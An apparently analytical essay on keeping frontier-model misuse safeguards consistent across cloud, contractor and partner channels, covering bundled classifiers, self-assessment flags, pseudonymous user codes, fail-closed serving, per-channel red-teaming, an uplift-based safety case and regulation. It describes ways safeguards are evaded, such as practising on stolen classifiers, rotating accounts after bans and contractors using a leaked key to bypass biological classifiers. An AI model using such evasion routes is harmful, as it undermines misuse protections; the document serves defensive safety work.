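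Some of what the clause required probably still applies. Anthropic promises to maintain the protections it activated in May 2025, which included classifiers on partners' platforms. It must also describe its safeguards in a Risk Report every three to six months, and either follow that description or report any departures. Its product rules for Fable go further than the policy by applying its live classifiers on every platform. But Anthropic can change those rules more easily than the policy, because policy changes need its board's approval.

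### Classifiers that come with the model

A developer can give every host the same classifiers by packaging them with the model weights, the classifier thresholds and the software that connects the parts. The host then runs the package as a unit. This also works for probes, which need the model's activations. These safeguards now add little computation, about 1% for Anthropic's latest published design.

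The larger drawback is that the classifiers are harder to keep secret. Every host that receives the package has a copy of them, and an attacker who steals one can practice on it in private. Updates may also be delayed, because a cloud company will want to test each new package before it replaces software that paying customers rely on. A contract can set a deadline for urgent fixes. Alternatively, the developer can run the model itself on the partner's machines, as Anthropic does on Microsoft Foundry. Fixes then arrive immediately, but customers' data goes to the developer, an arrangement that angered Bedrock's customers in June.

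A check that needs no separate classifier is easier to move to another channel. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to report whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, whether Claude refused, and, in one sentence, the reason for its assessment. The model has already processed the conversation, so the check adds only the instruction and a few words of output.

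On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false positive rate was 1%, which would mean 10,000 mistaken flags in a million harmless conversations, so it is better for choosing conversations to review than for blocking them. It also has the usual weakness of a model judging its own work, and the comparison leaves out misuse that both the method and the stronger classifier missed. Still, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found. In principle, any host of the model could run it, as long as someone receives the reports.

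### Telling end users apart

A deployer with 50,000 users behind one account can help the developer find a single attacker without revealing anyone's name:

1. The deployer combines each user's account number with a secret key to compute a code. The same user always gets the same code, and nobody without the key can work back to the account number.
2. The deployer attaches the code to every request that user makes.
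3. The developer or cloud company counts flagged requests by code. An attacker with 200 flagged requests out of 250 now stands out.
4. The developer blocks that code, and the other 49,999 people keep their access.

The OpenAI and Anthropic APIs already have an optional field for such a code. The code is only as reliable as the deployer's registration process. If an email address is enough to open an account, a blocked attacker can return with a new address and get a new code. A reseller can also invent codes and spread one customer's requests over 200 of them, although a deployer whose users all seem to appear once and never return would look suspicious.

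If each deployer uses its own key, the developer can't tell when codes from two companies belong to the same person. A key shared by all deployers would let the developer make that link, but it would also create a record of what each person does across many unrelated products. Separate keys seem better for most purposes.

### Making missing safeguards obvious

When one setting turned off the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the models kept answering, so nobody noticed. A safer system releases an answer only if it has a valid classifier verdict and confirmation that the exchange was logged. If a host forgets to install the classifier, customers get no answers and complain within minutes.

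A service that can't run without its classifier is less reliable. If the classifier is down for one hour a month, the service is too, unless a weaker model takes over. Testers also need exceptions, which should expire automatically so that temporary ones don't stay in place for months. After the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

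Developers can also check working channels from outside. Every hour, a program could send a known harmful request through each one and confirm that the system blocks and logs it. If the classifier misses 1% of harmful requests, one failure may be chance, but three in a row on unrelated requests would happen by chance only about one time in a million, so someone should investigate immediately.

### Shared warnings and closed channels

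A company that discovers a new jailbreak can warn the others that serve the same model. Anthropic said in its 2024 plan that it was developing a rapid process for sharing threat intelligence with partners. These warnings need little personal information, but the technique could leak from any company that receives one.

Warnings about people would be more useful against an attacker who splits questions across several platforms, but more dangerous when they are wrong. Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025. If it had shared each of those bans with three other companies that acted on it automatically, each user would have had to appeal four times. It would be fairer for a warning to prompt each company to review the case and make its own decision.

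The simplest remedy is to keep a model out of any channel that can't protect it. A developer can also restrict the model there instead of withholding it entirely. The 2025 policy listed temporary measures for a model whose safeguards weren't ready, including more sensitive monitoring and a switch to a less capable model for one subject. A developer could apply the same measures to a single channel. For example, Fable could pass every biology question to an older model on a platform without log review. Customers who chose the platform for its privacy would get worse answers, which would give them a reason to press the platform for the missing safeguard.

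### Testing each layer, the whole system and every channel

The AI Security Institute recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list those safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and then judge whether all this is sufficient. Developers can gather the evidence by attacking individual safeguards or the complete system. They need both kinds of test because they learn what to repair by testing each safeguard alone, but can measure the protection users actually encounter only by testing the complete system.

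Both tests cover only the channels the testers use, so testers should buy access to each channel as an ordinary customer would. Requests from an employee's account may take a different route through the system. The partner has to agree beforehand, since the test will look like an attack.

If a full exercise takes 200 hours, running one on each of five channels would take 1,000 hours. A developer could instead run the full exercise on one channel and then send the same fixed set of requests through all five. Suppose 10 of 1,000 harmful requests get through in the developer's app and 50 get through on a cloud platform. That difference is much too large to be due to chance, so the platform needs its own full exercise. With only 100 requests, the same rates would give 1 and 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the results are equal, the channels probably have the same classifiers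 with the same settings, but they might not withstand a patient attacker.

Fixed requests also can't test what happens after the model answers. For that, testers can open accounts, misuse them in an agreed way, and time how long each company takes to notice and suspend them. They can also record how many days pass before a jailbreak fixed in the app stops working through other channels.

Automation may make full exercises cheaper. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal in October, nearly three months early, with an automated system. Developers could run such a system on every channel instead of one, although Anthropic built its system to find jailbreaks, not to compare platforms.

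### From red-team effort to estimated risk

A developer needs more than test results to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Clymer and colleagues link test results to that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Their hypothetical developer has to show that its assistant doesn't raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a chosen threshold.

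The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of a dangerous project. Testers who are more competent than the average novice try to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as a model without safeguards would give), then plots a curve for each tester of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent.

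Bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main evaluation, instead of banning testers, the system tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their score. The added time is based on how long a second team takes to get past the identity checks with a new account. The developer then combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend.

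The last step, called the uplift model, estimates how much this delay reduces the risk. It needs to know how likely novices are to succeed after a given amount of work and how long they will keep trying. In a simplified version, if *n*(*t*) novices a year give up after *t* weeks and their chance of success by then is *s*(*t*), the expected number of successes is

*R* = Σ *n*(*t*) × *s*(*t*)

If the safeguards take *d* weeks to evade, a novice has *t* − *d* weeks left to use the assistant, so his chance of success falls to *s*(*t* − *d*). If that is lower than his chance without the assistant, he works without it.

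Suppose 100 novices a year make an attempt. Sixty give up after 4 weeks, thirty after 12 and ten after 50. Each week of work adds 0.002 percentage points to a novice's chance of success without an assistant, and 0.02 points with an unguarded one. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

| Situation | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
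| No assistant | 0.022 | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.220 | 0.198 |
| Safeguards that take 40 weeks to evade | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Safeguards that take 1 week to evade | 0.200 | 0.178 |

If the developer's threshold is 0.02 added successes per year, it can release the assistant with the 40-week safeguards. These safeguards work mainly by discouraging novices, since only the ten most persistent have any time left after evading them.

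After release, the testers keep searching for weaknesses, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate passes the threshold. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, a period they call arbitrary.

### When the safety case leaves out a channel

Suppose the developer measured the 40 weeks in its own app and forgot a channel where evasion takes one week. If every novice finds that channel, the assistant adds 0.178 successes a year, almost nine times the threshold. If only one in five finds it, the assistant adds about 0.044, still more than double the threshold.

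The developer would be wrong to claim that the deployed safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones, even though its arithmetic would be correct. That error would also weaken other parts of the argument. Measurements of how much a ban hinders an attacker don't apply in a channel that doesn't check identities. If another company controls the software, the developer can't promise repairs within a month and may not even receive the warning signs that should prompt them.

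For example, Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, omitted the platforms on which contractors were using its models without biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. Anthropic also concedes that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April.

In April, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited another flaw in the same platforms to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the report, but had not found it on its own. A safety case should therefore start with a list of every way to send the model a request, including those meant for staff and contractors.

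### Binding and voluntary duties

Developers have few legal duties that specifically concern third-party channels.

| Instrument | Binding? | Treatment of third-party channels |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft guidance on misuse | No | Names cloud APIs, open repositories and third-party deployers, and asks developers to consider them |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Requires them to mitigate systemic risks and give documentation to companies that build on their models |
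| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the Act | Asks for mitigations that suit how the developer releases and distributes the model |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large frontier developers | Counts making a model available to third parties as deployment, but sets no standard for each channel |

NIST's draft discusses channels in the most detail but is the least binding. The EU code comes closest to setting an enforceable expectation, because a company that ignores how it distributes a model will find it harder to show that it has met its duties under the Act. But a signatory could still use different safeguards on different platforms if it could defend each choice.

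California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. If a developer wrote in its framework that it applies the same classifiers on every platform, California could hold it to that. Because specific promises are enforceable, the law may encourage companies to make vague ones. Anthropic handles these legal requirements in a separate compliance framework, so dropping a clause from its scaling policy doesn't by itself change what California can enforce.

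GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for these laws. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve such frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%. The criteria cover risk management in general, so a low score doesn't mean that a company's safeguards differ across channels, and Anthropic's score predates its rewritten policy.

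### The privacy objection

Applying the same safeguards on every channel could reduce privacy if it means that someone reads every conversation. A hospital may choose a cloud platform so that no AI company stores its patients' records, and it would lose that option if the platform had to send every log to the developer. False positives make this worse, because reviewers may mistakenly open private conversations about an illness or a legal dispute.

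The objection is strong against central storage of logs but weaker against the other safeguards. A live classifier can check an exchange without storing it, and a code for each end user need not reveal who that user is. Developers could handle log storage by requiring equivalent assurance instead of identical measures, an approach suggested by the trusted-user clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy. A hospital that keeps its own logs could accept stricter identity checks and have its own staff investigate warnings. Nobody could then search for an attack spread over several such customers. That loss seems acceptable for a vetted hospital, but it would not be for an anonymous customer who asks for the same privacy.

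### The objection to central control

If the developer's safeguards apply everywhere its model is offered, its decisions do too. A customer it bans unfairly can't get the model through another platform. A company that sells a coding tool built on Claude competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, so it may not want Anthropic to monitor its customers. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, customers on Bedrock lost the model along with everyone else.

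Developers could give up some of this power without weakening protection. They could let the cloud company's staff review flagged traffic, as AWS does for Fable 5, keep safety data away from their product teams, and let an independent body hear appeals. Existing checks are weaker. Anthropic's policy calls for a third party to review about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. It requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is more capable than today's and the published version omits important information, although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time. Banned customers cannot appeal through either kind of review.

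Central control also has a technical drawback, because a mistake in the developer's classifiers affects every channel that depends on them. A cloud company that adds its own classifier may catch some of what the developer's classifiers miss, so the developer should set minimum safeguards for its partners and let them add more.

### The open-weight objection

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, which may weaken the case for guarding every route to a closed model. Anthropic's 2025 policy acknowledged that it might be difficult or impossible for a model to pass the required red-teaming if its developer released the weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards by further training.

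The uplift model shows when the objection holds. It measures how much an assistant adds to the existing risk, which is higher when a capable open model is available. Suppose an open model gives novices half as much help per week as the developer's assistant. In the example above, novices would then succeed 0.11 times a year without the assistant. An assistant with 40-week safeguards would add nothing, because even the most persistent novice would do better with the open model. But a forgotten channel with one-week safeguards would raise the total to 0.20, so closing it would prevent nearly half of the expected successes.

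If the open model were as good as the assistant, closing the channel would prevent nothing. A developer could use that comparison to excuse weak safeguards, since its own model would add little risk. Anthropic's current policy partly guards against this by committing the company to acknowledge a high absolute risk even if its own contribution is small, and by requiring its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on such a comparison.

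For a given capability, equal safeguards therefore give society time to build defenses before open models catch up. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the example of strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.
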